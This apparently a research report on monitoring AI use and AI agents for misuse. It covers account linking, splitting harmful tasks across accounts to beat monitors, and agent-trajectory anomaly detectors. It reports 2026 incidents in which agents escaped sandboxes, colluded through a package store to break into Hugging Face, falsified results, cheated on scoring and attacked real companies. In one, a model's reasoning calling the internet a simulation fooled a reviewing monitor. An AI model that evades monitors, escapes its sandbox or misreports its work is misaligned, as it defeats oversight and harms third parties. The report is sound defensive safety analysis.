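The result changes if the monitor can recognize honest users. Suppose most honest requests for a piece come from a software company that has asked for it many times, while the attacker arrives through a new account. The monitor can then block requests from new accounts without blocking the company's. In Sun and colleagues' data, a rule of this kind stopped all single-attempt attacks while blocking about 0.8 percent of the honest requests for the same pieces. When each honest user also arrived through a new, unrecognizable account, being new no longer distinguished attackers from honest users, and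 stopping every attack meant blocking 17.5 percent of those honest requests.

#### Second attempts

Even the favorable case holds only if the attacker tries once. Sun and colleagues prove that if the monitor must keep false blocks at a fixed low rate, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows. If a task needs four pieces and the monitor blocks 60 percent of new accounts' requests for each, an attacker with one attempt per piece gets all four 2.6 percent of the time. That rises to 72 percent with five independent attempts per piece and 98 percent with ten. The monitor also refuses most honest newcomers who ask once for one of these pieces.

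Attackers also learn more from repeated attempts than the provider does, because they find out at once whether a request got through, while the provider doesn't find out whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user. In simulations, attackers who learned from these results succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for attackers who never adapted.

#### The experiment with 91 tasks

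Sun and colleagues tested practical monitors on 91 harmful programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. The tasks required 365 pieces of functionality. The researchers also collected 11,393 benign requests, each asking for one of these pieces in an innocent context, and ran tests to confirm that the answer to each request provided the piece. A monitor could block at most 1 percent of these requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones.

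They compared ten policies, one of which had no defense at all. None met both limits and reliably stopped attacks.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted version of Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact knowledge of the piece each request supplies | 0% | 22.3% |
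| Knowledge of who combines the answers, which no provider has | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show the difference between understanding a request and knowing where its answer goes. A monitor with perfect understanding had to block more than a fifth of the honest requests for the same functionality to stop all the attacks. The practical monitors could often tell that a request supplied one of the pieces, but they blocked attackers at nearly the same rate as matched honest users.

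On 11 groups of tasks that the researchers had not used to develop the monitors, with many matched benign requests, every policy within the limits let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them on the second. The monitors did better when benign requests for the same pieces were scarce. With one benign request for each of the attacker's, the best policy within the limits held attack success to about 40 percent on the first attempt, but it rose to 84 percent by the fifth.

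This is consistent with the results of Brown and colleagues, who compared attacks with general coding and chat traffic, in which few honest users were doing the same work as the attacker. Sun and colleagues deliberately added many such users. They also gave every monitor only the requests and account information, whereas Brown and colleagues' system could also read what the agent had done. The monitor should therefore be most effective when attackers do unusual work and leave shared traces, and least effective on work that thousands of engineers do every day.

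We don't know how often real attacks resemble Sun and colleagues' test, because its tasks were synthetic and no public data show how many attackers can obtain accounts with no detectable connection to each other. Many probably can't, because they reuse payment cards, servers or wording. The theorem applies to attackers who leave no such trace.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

A provider can avoid the theorem's limits by obtaining information that the requests don't contain, or by making each new account expensive or difficult to get. The options Sun and colleagues list include reputation, payment, privacy-preserving credentials and reliable links between accounts.

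If a provider requires every customer to show a passport, it can recognize 30 accounts as one person's and keep a banned person from returning. But the check ties customers' questions to their legal names, shuts out people without suitable documents and may deter others who fear a ban. It also doesn't stop attackers who steal identities or pay other people to open accounts.

**Fees for new accounts.** Suppose each account costs $20 to open and a baseline limits it to 50 requests before somebody checks it. Collecting a million answers would take 20,000 accounts and $400,000 in fees. But someone who needs four pieces of code could open an account for each and pay $80. If the monitor blocked 60 percent of new accounts' requests, the attacker would need ten accounts on average, or $200. Like a limit on volume, the fee would do little against a small number of very harmful requests. A software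 company wouldn't notice the fee, but it could keep out a student in a poor country. A provider could refund it after several months of ordinary use, but the student would still need the money up front.

A provider could reserve its riskier features for accounts with a long record of ordinary use. This would put honest users into the recognizable groups that helped the monitor in Sun and colleagues' data. But new customers would have to wait, and stolen accounts with good records would become more valuable.

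A privacy-preserving credential could let an AI provider tell that two accounts have the same owner without learning the owner's name. An independent organization would check a person's identity once and issue a credential that always produces the same code number at that provider. If the credential produced a different number at each provider, companies couldn't combine their records to follow a person, but they also couldn't detect a task that an attacker had split across providers. The organization would still have to check identity documents, and people without them would still be excluded.

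A provider can also restrict what accounts can obtain without linking them. Sun and colleagues mention limiting an agent's tools, running its code in isolation and requiring authorization for particular uses. A hospital's security team, for example, could get permission for work that a new personal account could not do. The provider doesn't have to monitor everyone's requests, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than large companies.

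### Looking across requests while customers hold the data

Any monitor that connects requests has to keep them for a while. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company by default keeps requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers.

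*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's proposed compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which the company designed with more than 100 customers. These customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

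The service entered public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that when the monitor finds a threat, it creates a "Safety Case" containing no prompts or answers. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates. Neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stay within its systems.

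This division of work is well suited to cases of stolen credentials. The monitor can detect related, unusual activity across several of a bank's accounts, and the bank can ask the employees whether the work is theirs. The bank's staff may also be the only people allowed to read the conversations. But as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer must now staff the alert queue. Its reviewers therefore spend the time on false alarms that Anthropic's reviewers would otherwise have spent.

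The design is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the warning goes to the organization that is misusing the model. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing which organizations may use the service. OpenAI has been testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. OpenAI could therefore learn of misuse that a dishonest customer would ignore, but the customer has to trust that the signal reveals no more than OpenAI says.

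Keeping each customer's data separate also makes it harder to connect activity across customers. If an attacker steals one key from each of 30 companies and uses each key for a small part of the same job, each company's monitor detects only one slightly unusual account, with a probability of misuse near the top of the table of weak evidence. The 66 percent appears only if someone combines all 30 accounts. Anthropic doesn't say in its descriptions of the service whether its systems compare traffic across customers. They could do so without sharing conversations if each monitor sent a score and an embedding to a central system. But an embedding carries information about the original text, so customers who chose the service to keep their data in their own environment might object.

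## Watching agents for departures from their usual behavior

Linking accounts can expose people who split harmful work across them, but it doesn't help when an honest customer's agent does something the customer never asked for. To catch that, a monitor has to examine the agent's actions.

### What an agent's baseline contains

A baseline for an agent can describe which tools it calls, in what order, with what arguments (the details it gives a tool, such as a file name or an amount), on which systems, and for which task. For example, a shop's refund agent normally looks up the order, checks the refund policy, pays the refund and emails the customer. A list of its usual tools is enough to detect a call to a tool that resets passwords. The monitor also needs the order of the calls to detect a refund paid before the policy check, and the arguments to detect a $900 refund on a $40 order. It needs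 the target system to detect a search of the payroll database, and a record of the task to detect a refund to a customer who had only asked about opening hours.

Each addition also makes harmless behavior more likely to look new. An agent with 20 tools can make 400 different pairs of consecutive calls and 8,000 different sequences of three, so even a long history will leave out many legitimate sequences.

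### Learning the normal order of tool calls

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector that needs only the log of a gateway between an agent and its tools. It doesn't use the agent's instructions or reasoning, which a monitoring team often can't get. They tested it on two agents they had built themselves. One matches patients' symptoms to hospital departments, and the other files purchase requests for a carmaker. The detector, TraceAegis, works as follows:

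1. It studies normal runs and gives each tool a level, according to how early the agent calls it. The clinic agent first gets a list of symptom keywords, then asks which departments to recommend, then fetches each department's checklist. The departments' tools share a level because the agent can consult them in any order.
2. It splits each run into chains that descend through the levels. A run that ends with orthopedics and psychiatry becomes two chains, one for each department.
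3. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each chain normally occurs. For example, knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics.
4. When a new run comes in, TraceAegis checks whether each of its chains has occurred before. If so, the language model checks whether the conditions fit. A failure at either point raises an alarm.

For each agent, the researchers produced 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs contained an unfamiliar sequence of calls, caused by an improper request or a manipulated tool response. The other half followed a familiar sequence that was wrong for the case, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

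They report F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and detection rate *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis scored 0.965 on the clinic agent and 0.932 on the purchasing agent. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 and 0.842 when it judged the runs without the profiles. On the purchasing agent, the check on order caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five language models the researchers tried. The check on conditions depended heavily on the model, catching 130 of the other 150 abnormal runs with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with the much smaller Gemma-3-27B.

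These scores come from a test in which about half the runs were abnormal. They imply about 10 false alarms among 300 normal clinic runs. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, fewer than 3 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers planted 140 departures from the agent's usual workflow, and TraceAegis detected 132. In one case, the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. This is better evidence than the results from the simulated clinic, but the agent follows the same five stages on every job. A general coding agent, which may read, edit and test files in almost any order, would be much harder to profile this way.

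TraceAegis can add relations between tools to its profile but never remove them. If one bad run gets into the training records, its sequence of calls counts as normal from then on, and only the check on conditions can catch a repeat. The profile also can't narrow when the agent stops doing some kind of work.

### Matching actions to the task

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, first tried a simpler method that turned each step of an agent's plan into an embedding and averaged the embeddings, so that one list of numbers described the whole run. Standard outlier detectors then looked for unusual averages. This worked badly because one wrong step in ten has only a tenth of the weight in the average.

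The test set contained 1,000 normal runs and 836 that GPT-5 had altered by inserting one to three steps that didn't belong. The best of the standard detectors, a variational autoencoder, scored an F1 of 0.69 and found 57 percent of the altered runs. The other two, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, scored 0.55 and 0.53. Flagging every run would have scored about 0.63.

Advani then trained a model to produce similar embeddings for a task's description and the actions that suit it, and the F1 score rose to about 0.82. The final system, Trajectory Guard, also learns which steps normally follow one another, and it scored 0.92. A run can be wrong for its task even if every action in it is ordinary, and an average of the actions can't reveal this.

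Some general language models did about as well when asked to judge the same runs. Gemini Flash 1.5 scored 0.95 but took 0.6 seconds per run, compared with 0.03 seconds for Trajectory Guard. The difference in speed matters for a monitor that has to approve each action before the agent carries it out.

Trajectory Guard also caught 86 percent of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92 percent of 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal runs, so these results don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent on both.

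### Training on damaged runs

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took successful agent runs, damaged one step in each, and had a language model continue from there as if the damaged step had happened. This produced 31,742 pairs of normal and damaged runs covering 13 tasks, from mathematics to web browsing. They used 90 percent of the data to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to recognize damaged runs and find the first bad step.

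The trained model, TrajAD, scored an F1 of 0.82 on the remaining runs, compared with 0.70 for Qwen3-4B without the training. It correctly identified and described the bad step in 54 percent of cases, while none of the untrained models reached 10 percent. An operator who knows where a run went wrong can return the agent to the step before the error instead of starting over.

TrajAD learns from labeled examples of bad runs, so it resembles a bank's fraud classifier more than an anomaly detector. Most of these examples show poor work rather than misconduct. The agent makes errors, wastes steps, or carries on when the task is already finished or impossible.

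### How artificial the anomalies are

Many of the artificial anomalies are easier to recognize than real misbehavior would be. In one of Advani's examples, an agent looking up new rock music closes the music app and opens a podcast app, which serves no purpose. Real agents have caused harm through long series of actions that all served their assigned task. Advani acknowledges that relying on anomalies written by a language model risks circularity.

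Real runs can also be far longer than those in research datasets. Normal runs in the TraceAegis data average five tool calls for the clinic agent and nine for the purchasing agent, while two of the runs in which Claude models entered real companies' systems in 2026 lasted about 1,900 and 2,100 actions. Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten.

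The closest match to the 2026 incidents is TrajAD's category of agents that carry on with an impossible task. Many of the agents in those incidents had been given tasks they couldn't complete as intended, and looked for another way to complete them.

None of the three studies measured false alarms after the agent's own model was retrained or replaced. *TrajAD* comes closest to testing a change of task. It left all tasks in simulated physical surroundings out of one detector's training, then tested the detector on those tasks. This detector identified damaged runs almost as well as one trained on the tasks, with an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.84, but it located the bad step in 38 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent. The damage was of the same three kinds as before, so the result doesn't extend to new kinds of misbehavior.

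### A coding agent that starts reading credentials

Suppose a coding agent has done 200 jobs for a company without opening a file of passwords. On its next job, it opens one and logs in to the customer database. The file, the target system and the sequence of actions are all new, so a monitor using any baseline built from the 200 jobs would raise an alarm.

There are two possible explanations. An engineer may have asked the agent to move customer records to a new database, which requires a login. Or the engineer may have asked it only to fix a failing test, but the test needed data that the agent wasn't allowed to read, so the agent searched for a password and used somebody else's.

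| Record | The agent's task changed | The agent exceeded its task |
|---|---|---|
| Work ticket | Asks for the move and names the database | Asks for a fix to one test |
| Access-control log | An administrator gave the agent a temporary login that morning | Nobody gave the agent a login |
| Agent's tool log | Opens the one file that the ticket mentions | Fails to log in twice, then searches several folders |
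| Database log | The agent's own login copies the listed tables | An engineer's login is active on the agent's machine |
| Agent's explanation | The password is necessary for the task | The password is necessary for the task |

The ticket and the access-control log are the strongest evidence because they record what people asked for and allowed. The tool log is supporting evidence, since a search that begins right after a refusal suggests the agent was working around a restriction. The agent's explanation is nearly useless here. It may even be sincere in both cases, because the agent did need a password to finish.

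A monitor that receives the ticket and the access-control log along with the tool calls could dismiss the first alarm without human review. This works only if the agent can't edit either record and the ticket identifies its author. Otherwise, an instruction from a web page or another agent could pass for a new task. Some tickets will also be too vague. If the engineer wrote "get this test passing, whatever it takes", a reviewer would have to ask what "whatever it takes" was supposed to include.

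### Copies, updates and bad beginnings

Comparing an agent with its peer group relies on most of the group behaving normally. This assumption is less safe for copies of one AI model than for cardholders, who don't usually all take up the same bad habit on the same day. Copies of a model can, because they have the same training and may meet the same obstacle.

Suppose 100 copies of an agent each contact five outside systems a day. A software update breaks something they all depend on, and 80 of them start looking for a replacement on unapproved sites, contacting 25 systems a day. The group's average rises to 21, with a standard deviation of 8. The 80 agents that changed are half a standard deviation above average, while the 20 that kept to their approved systems are two standard deviations below it, so a peer-group monitor would flag the 20 instead of the 80. Discarding the quarter of the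 group farthest from the rest, as Weston and colleagues did with card accounts, would remove all 20 of the well-behaved agents.

The jump from five to 25 would still show up in each agent's own history and in the total for the whole group. Another remedy is to compare the agents with a different model that does similar work. Shared failures do help investigators in one way, because once they confirm that one copy misbehaved, they know to check every other run that used the same model on the same task.

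A model update creates the opposite problem, because it can suddenly make an agent's history irrelevant. If the new model always searches a project before opening any file, and the old one never did, a detector like TraceAegis could flag every run on the first day.

An update can also change how often an agent does harm. Anthropic tested several of its models on simulated tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were working in. Claude Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. An update can also make one harmful behavior less frequent and another more frequent. Opus 4.8 tried to escape in 35 percent of runs, down from 48 percent for Opus 4.7, but it took severely harmful actions in 39 percent of runs of a simulated hacking exercise, up from 22 percent.

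An operator can prepare for an update by running the new model on a sample of old tasks in an isolated copy of the real system and using those runs as a temporary baseline. The results may not carry over perfectly. Anthropic warns that its own models took severely harmful actions in the exercise only when they correctly treated something about the situation as fake in their reasoning.

An agent that misbehaves from its first day has no history of good behavior to compare against. A bank can compare a new customer with other new customers, but an agent's closest peers may be copies with the same fault. The safest baseline for a new agent is probably a set of runs that people have reviewed, even if the set is small.

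### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were doing hacking exercises, many of which could not be solved by the permitted method. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly in the hope of learning how the exercises were scored.

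OpenAI's teams observed misaligned agent activity in late May but didn't raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. On June 26, an agent gained administrator access to the package store. A security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4, the agents made so many requests that the store stopped working. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of tests, fixed the weakness behind the administrator access and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' messages. It approved a restart on July 7.

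By the next day, agents were exchanging messages through the new store. Within three hours of the first message on what became their main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. The outage was a very obvious anomaly, and it led to an investigation. But the agents' tendency to communicate and cheat remained after OpenAI fixed the technical weakness. When an alarm involves an agent, investigators need to explain the agent's behavior as well as fix the weakness it used.

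The store's own records would have made a poor baseline, because a monitor trained on them would have treated cheating as normal. METR estimates that under 5 percent of the entries it sampled, excluding the agents' messages, looked like ordinary use of the store. Most of the rest seemed related to cheating. The same traffic would have stood out sharply against records from a team of human engineers, who use such a store to install software.

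Whether joining the attack looked unusual would also have depended heavily on the choice of peer group. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board shortly before the attack joined in. Participation was therefore normal within that group but rare among all the agents in the experiments, at about 2 percent if there were 30,000 of them.

The records weren't entirely reliable either. In about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed, agents had falsified results while testing ways to make it look as if they had run a different command. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. An operator should therefore also keep records on systems the agent can't reach.

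Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says a correlation between several signals exposed the break-in. The agents had begun spreading through its systems on the afternoon of July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. Much of the activity had already ended because a large share of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

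Hugging Face had an advantage over OpenAI in detecting the agents because they were intruders on its systems, and its records covered years of mostly legitimate use by other people. OpenAI's recent records of the package store came largely from the agents themselves.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and, on July 30, reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. It found a fourth in August. All four happened during hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

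Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts but stopped once it recognized they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried repeatedly to abandon the exercise, and eventually entered a third party's machine.

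The four separate runs in the Opus 4.7 case all made the same mistake about the same company, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed it.

Anthropic noticed none of this while it was happening. The earliest of the first three incidents took place in April, according to the blogger Willison (2026), so it went undiscovered for about three months. The fourth took place in January and went undiscovered for about seven. Anthropic's original search missed it, and the company found it only while gathering transcripts for METR. The public repository, by contrast, removed the malicious package within an hour.

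Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million.

The most useful warning sign was a connection to a public internet address, which required no baseline to detect. These models weren't supposed to reach the internet at all, so a single connection should have raised an alarm. Mythos 5 made its first such connection around its 30th action and published the package around its 1,400th, so an alarm at the first connection would have left plenty of time to intervene. The same alarm wouldn't work where internet access is part of the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident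 in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and the model took unauthorized actions there.

A baseline of which systems each model contacted would have been much more useful than a baseline of hacking techniques, because the models were supposed to be hacking. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, run on the transcripts afterward, flagged more than 40 percent of the turns, including many before the models had reached the internet. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its assigned target and then turned to a company it had never contacted before, which was a clear departure within that run even though its methods were not.

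Anthropic tested two other monitors on the transcripts. One is the automatic check in Claude Code that denies dangerous actions. The other reviews transcripts afterward for sabotage and recklessness, and normally reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

| Model in the incident | Actions the automatic check would have denied | Result of the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, probably too few to catch the incident |
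| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident |

The later review failed on Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of them. But it caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm. It would be safer to run the review twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to investigate if either review raises an alarm.

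A copy of the same model can be a good judge if it doesn't see the earlier reasoning. Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of actions from the incident, one at a time, and the copies labeled 79 percent as probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions. This suggests that the accumulated history of the run was part of the problem, and a copy used as a monitor doesn't have to see that history.

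Copies may still share other faults. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts from the OpenAI incident, although about 5 percent of the agents involved ran on the same model. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that Sol had given a deliberately misleading account. An operator could reduce this risk by using another developer's model as the monitor, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

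Since the incidents, Anthropic has built monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox, and it reports that they reliably catch the behavior in these transcripts. Anthropic built them with this kind of failure in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle other kinds.

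## When unusual use and harmful use are different things

Anomaly-based monitoring relies on harm being rare and looking different from ordinary use, which is true of only some kinds of harm.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | A thief spends $82,314 in two days with a key that normally costs its owner $180 a month | A chemist starts a new project and sends ten times as many requests, on a topic new to the account |
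| **Usual** | A scammer asks for help with short, friendly messages, or an agent cheats on a test on which most agents cheat | An agent summarizes support tickets every three hours |

A monitor that measures only how unusual a session is can distinguish the rows of this table, but it can't separate harmful sessions from harmless ones. It raises a false alarm for the chemist and misses the scammer.

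Harmful use seems to be rare across large services, though providers can count only what they catch. It can be common within the group that a monitor uses as its baseline. Suppose honest accounts in a group average 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and scam accounts send 300. The monitor calculates the average and standard deviation from all the accounts and flags any account more than three standard deviations above the average. If 1 percent of the accounts are scams, the threshold is about 187 and the monitor flags all of them. If 10 percent are scams, the threshold rises to about 310 and the monitor flags none. Statisticians call this masking. A baseline built on the median resists masking better, but it can't expose a practice that most of the group shares.

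Use of a stolen account usually looks different from the owner's use, but when account holders misuse their own accounts, the activity often doesn't look unusual. For example, a teenager might ask a chatbot to improve the wording of a message telling a parent about a broken phone and a new number. A scammer who plans to ask the parent for money might make the same request.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives a similar example in which someone tells a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult may be grooming the child, while an older sibling may be planning a surprise present. Only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so nobody has measured how well automated systems tell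 them apart.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network-security researchers Sommer and Paxson asked why companies used so few of the anomaly detectors that researchers had built, even though machine learning was succeeding at tasks such as filtering spam and recommending products. Much of their answer rests on four premises. Language models that can read and explain a flagged session have weakened some of these premises more than others.

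**Machine learning is better at finding what resembles known examples than at finding something new.** A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, while an anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal behavior. Treating everything else as suspect would work only if those examples included every kind of legitimate behavior, which they never do.

This premise still largely holds. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's computer systems and attacked them in 26 ways. A complete detection system, with Google's Gemini 4 reading some of the alerts, found 61 percent of the attacks in its main test, but only 17 percent when the attacks were of types that hadn't been used to tune it. One security analyst quoted in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) thinks language models "can't detect alerts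 they weren't trained on". That is probably too strong for AI usage, because a model that has read about thousands of frauds may recognize deception in a new one.

A bad product recommendation does a shop almost no harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Language models reduce the work of dismissing false alarms, but they also dismiss real attacks. In Canale's tests, models without a policy limiting their decisions dismissed 90 percent of the false alarms they saw, along with 31 to 44 percent of the attacks.

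*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) found the same weakness in agents that could search for evidence. The study replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave the agents 1,247 security alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. Five common agent designs missed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean the agent searched for the wrong thing. Having an agent review its own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

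Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third settles the dispute. It missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test is therefore good evidence that the simpler designs fail but weak evidence that the new one would handle subtler cases.

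An anomaly score measures how improbable a session is, but not what the user was doing or whether it was wrong. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap, and language models have narrowed it considerably. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method Anthropic uses to monitor AI that operates a computer. A model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries, so that a reviewer can see harm that only becomes apparent across many interactions.

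An explanation can still be wrong. Canale found that models closed even more alerts about real attacks when the attacker had planted a cover story in the records they read. Models also lack local knowledge. An analyst in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* had tried using them to sort alerts and found them "often too generic" for customers' unusual systems. They also can't determine whether anyone approved an agent's action unless they have a record of the approval.

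**Traffic is too varied.** Sommer and Paxson pointed out that even basic measures of network traffic, such as its volume and the mix of programs producing it, fluctuate enormously over short periods. AI usage also varies enormously, as it did among JetBrains engineers. Using a language model to explain alarms does not make this usage steadier.

Canale's simulated employees behaved much more alike than real people do. Making them more varied didn't change which detection methods worked best. But on 58 days of real login records, with a limit of ten false alarms a day, the methods only once detected the activity of a team hired to play the attackers. Those records came from a single source and lacked the tables that linked people to devices in the simulation, so the simulation's lack of variety was only part of the problem.

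#### The defenders' reply

Someone who accepts all four premises can still defend anomaly detection on the grounds that it only has to help people decide where to look, not prove harm. It can also draw attention to harm that nobody has yet described.

Canale's results support this reply. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, baselines of normal behavior alone found 7 percent of the attacks, and carefully tuned rules found 52 percent. Adding up weak signals about the same person or device, with more weight on rare ones, found 63 percent. Extending suspicion to linked people and devices raised this to 71 percent. One kind of attack, copying unusually large amounts of data, escaped detection until Canale added a separate baseline for each user, database table and hour. These baselines caught 29 of 39 cases.

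Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to give each anomaly detector a narrow target and to understand why it works. By that standard, a baseline for an agent that does one job is much more promising than a single baseline for everything people do with a chatbot.

### People who are always unusual

False alarms aren't random, and someone whose ordinary behavior is rare may trigger one every month. If a monitor instead wrongly flagged a random 1 percent of users each month, a user would have about an 11 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

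A monitor can have a low overall false positive rate and still wrongly flag a small group far more often than everyone else. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100,000 users write in a minority language, and the monitor wrongly flags 10 percent of them but only 0.9 percent of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is about 1 percent, but the minority-language users, who are 1 percent of all users, receive about 10 percent of the false alarms.

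*Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that "mainstream" behavior tends to follow the habits of the majority, so a detector may flag minorities more often. *FairOD* (2020) adds that this error can reinforce itself. Investigators find more wrongdoing in the groups they check most, which seems to justify checking them even more, while the majority gets too little attention.

The choice of detector can affect which users are wrongly flagged. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two equally large groups with equal shares of true outliers, then removed members of one group at random. An isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, wrongly flagged more of the smaller group. The local outlier factor, which compares each point with its nearest neighbors, wrongly flagged more of the larger one. A detector designed for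 fairness treated the two groups about equally in this test, but it was unfair to a group made up of many small subgroups. The data were artificial, so a provider would have to test a detector on its own users to see which groups it disadvantages.

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) criticizes Denmark's benefits system for using unusual household, family and residency patterns to search for fraud. One algorithm, Really Single, predicts whether a person claiming a pension or childcare benefit lives alone. Amnesty International objects that its inputs include "atypical" living arrangements without a clear definition of the term. A married couple could look suspicious on this basis simply because one of them lives in residential care.

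A disabled person who dictates requests, or uses software that sends them in bursts, might look unusual to an AI-usage monitor without doing anything harmful. No one seems to have published measurements of how often such monitors wrongly flag disabled people or speakers of minority languages.

Reading the flagged sessions may not correct the problem, because automated judgments of content also vary by language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on hate speech in eleven languages. Some test cases were hateful but contained no offensive words, and others were harmless but looked like hate. The table shows the results for two of the systems in three of the languages.

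| | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Wordless hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 26% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard, English | 61% | 1% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69% | 16% |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin letters | 57% | 40% |

These rates come from deliberately difficult cases, and the two systems were built to judge requests to AI models, not hate speech. They would flag far fewer ordinary messages. The differences between languages are more informative than the rates. A larger Qwen3Guard model was much better than a small one at ranking hateful cases above harmless ones in nine languages, but it was hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi written in Latin letters. Better models can therefore widen the gap between languages.

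An AI model's own refusals may also make harmless use look suspicious. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that a Mistral model refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A user whose harmless requests keep getting refused will probably rephrase them and try again, and a monitor could wrongly flag this as an attempt to get around the safeguards.

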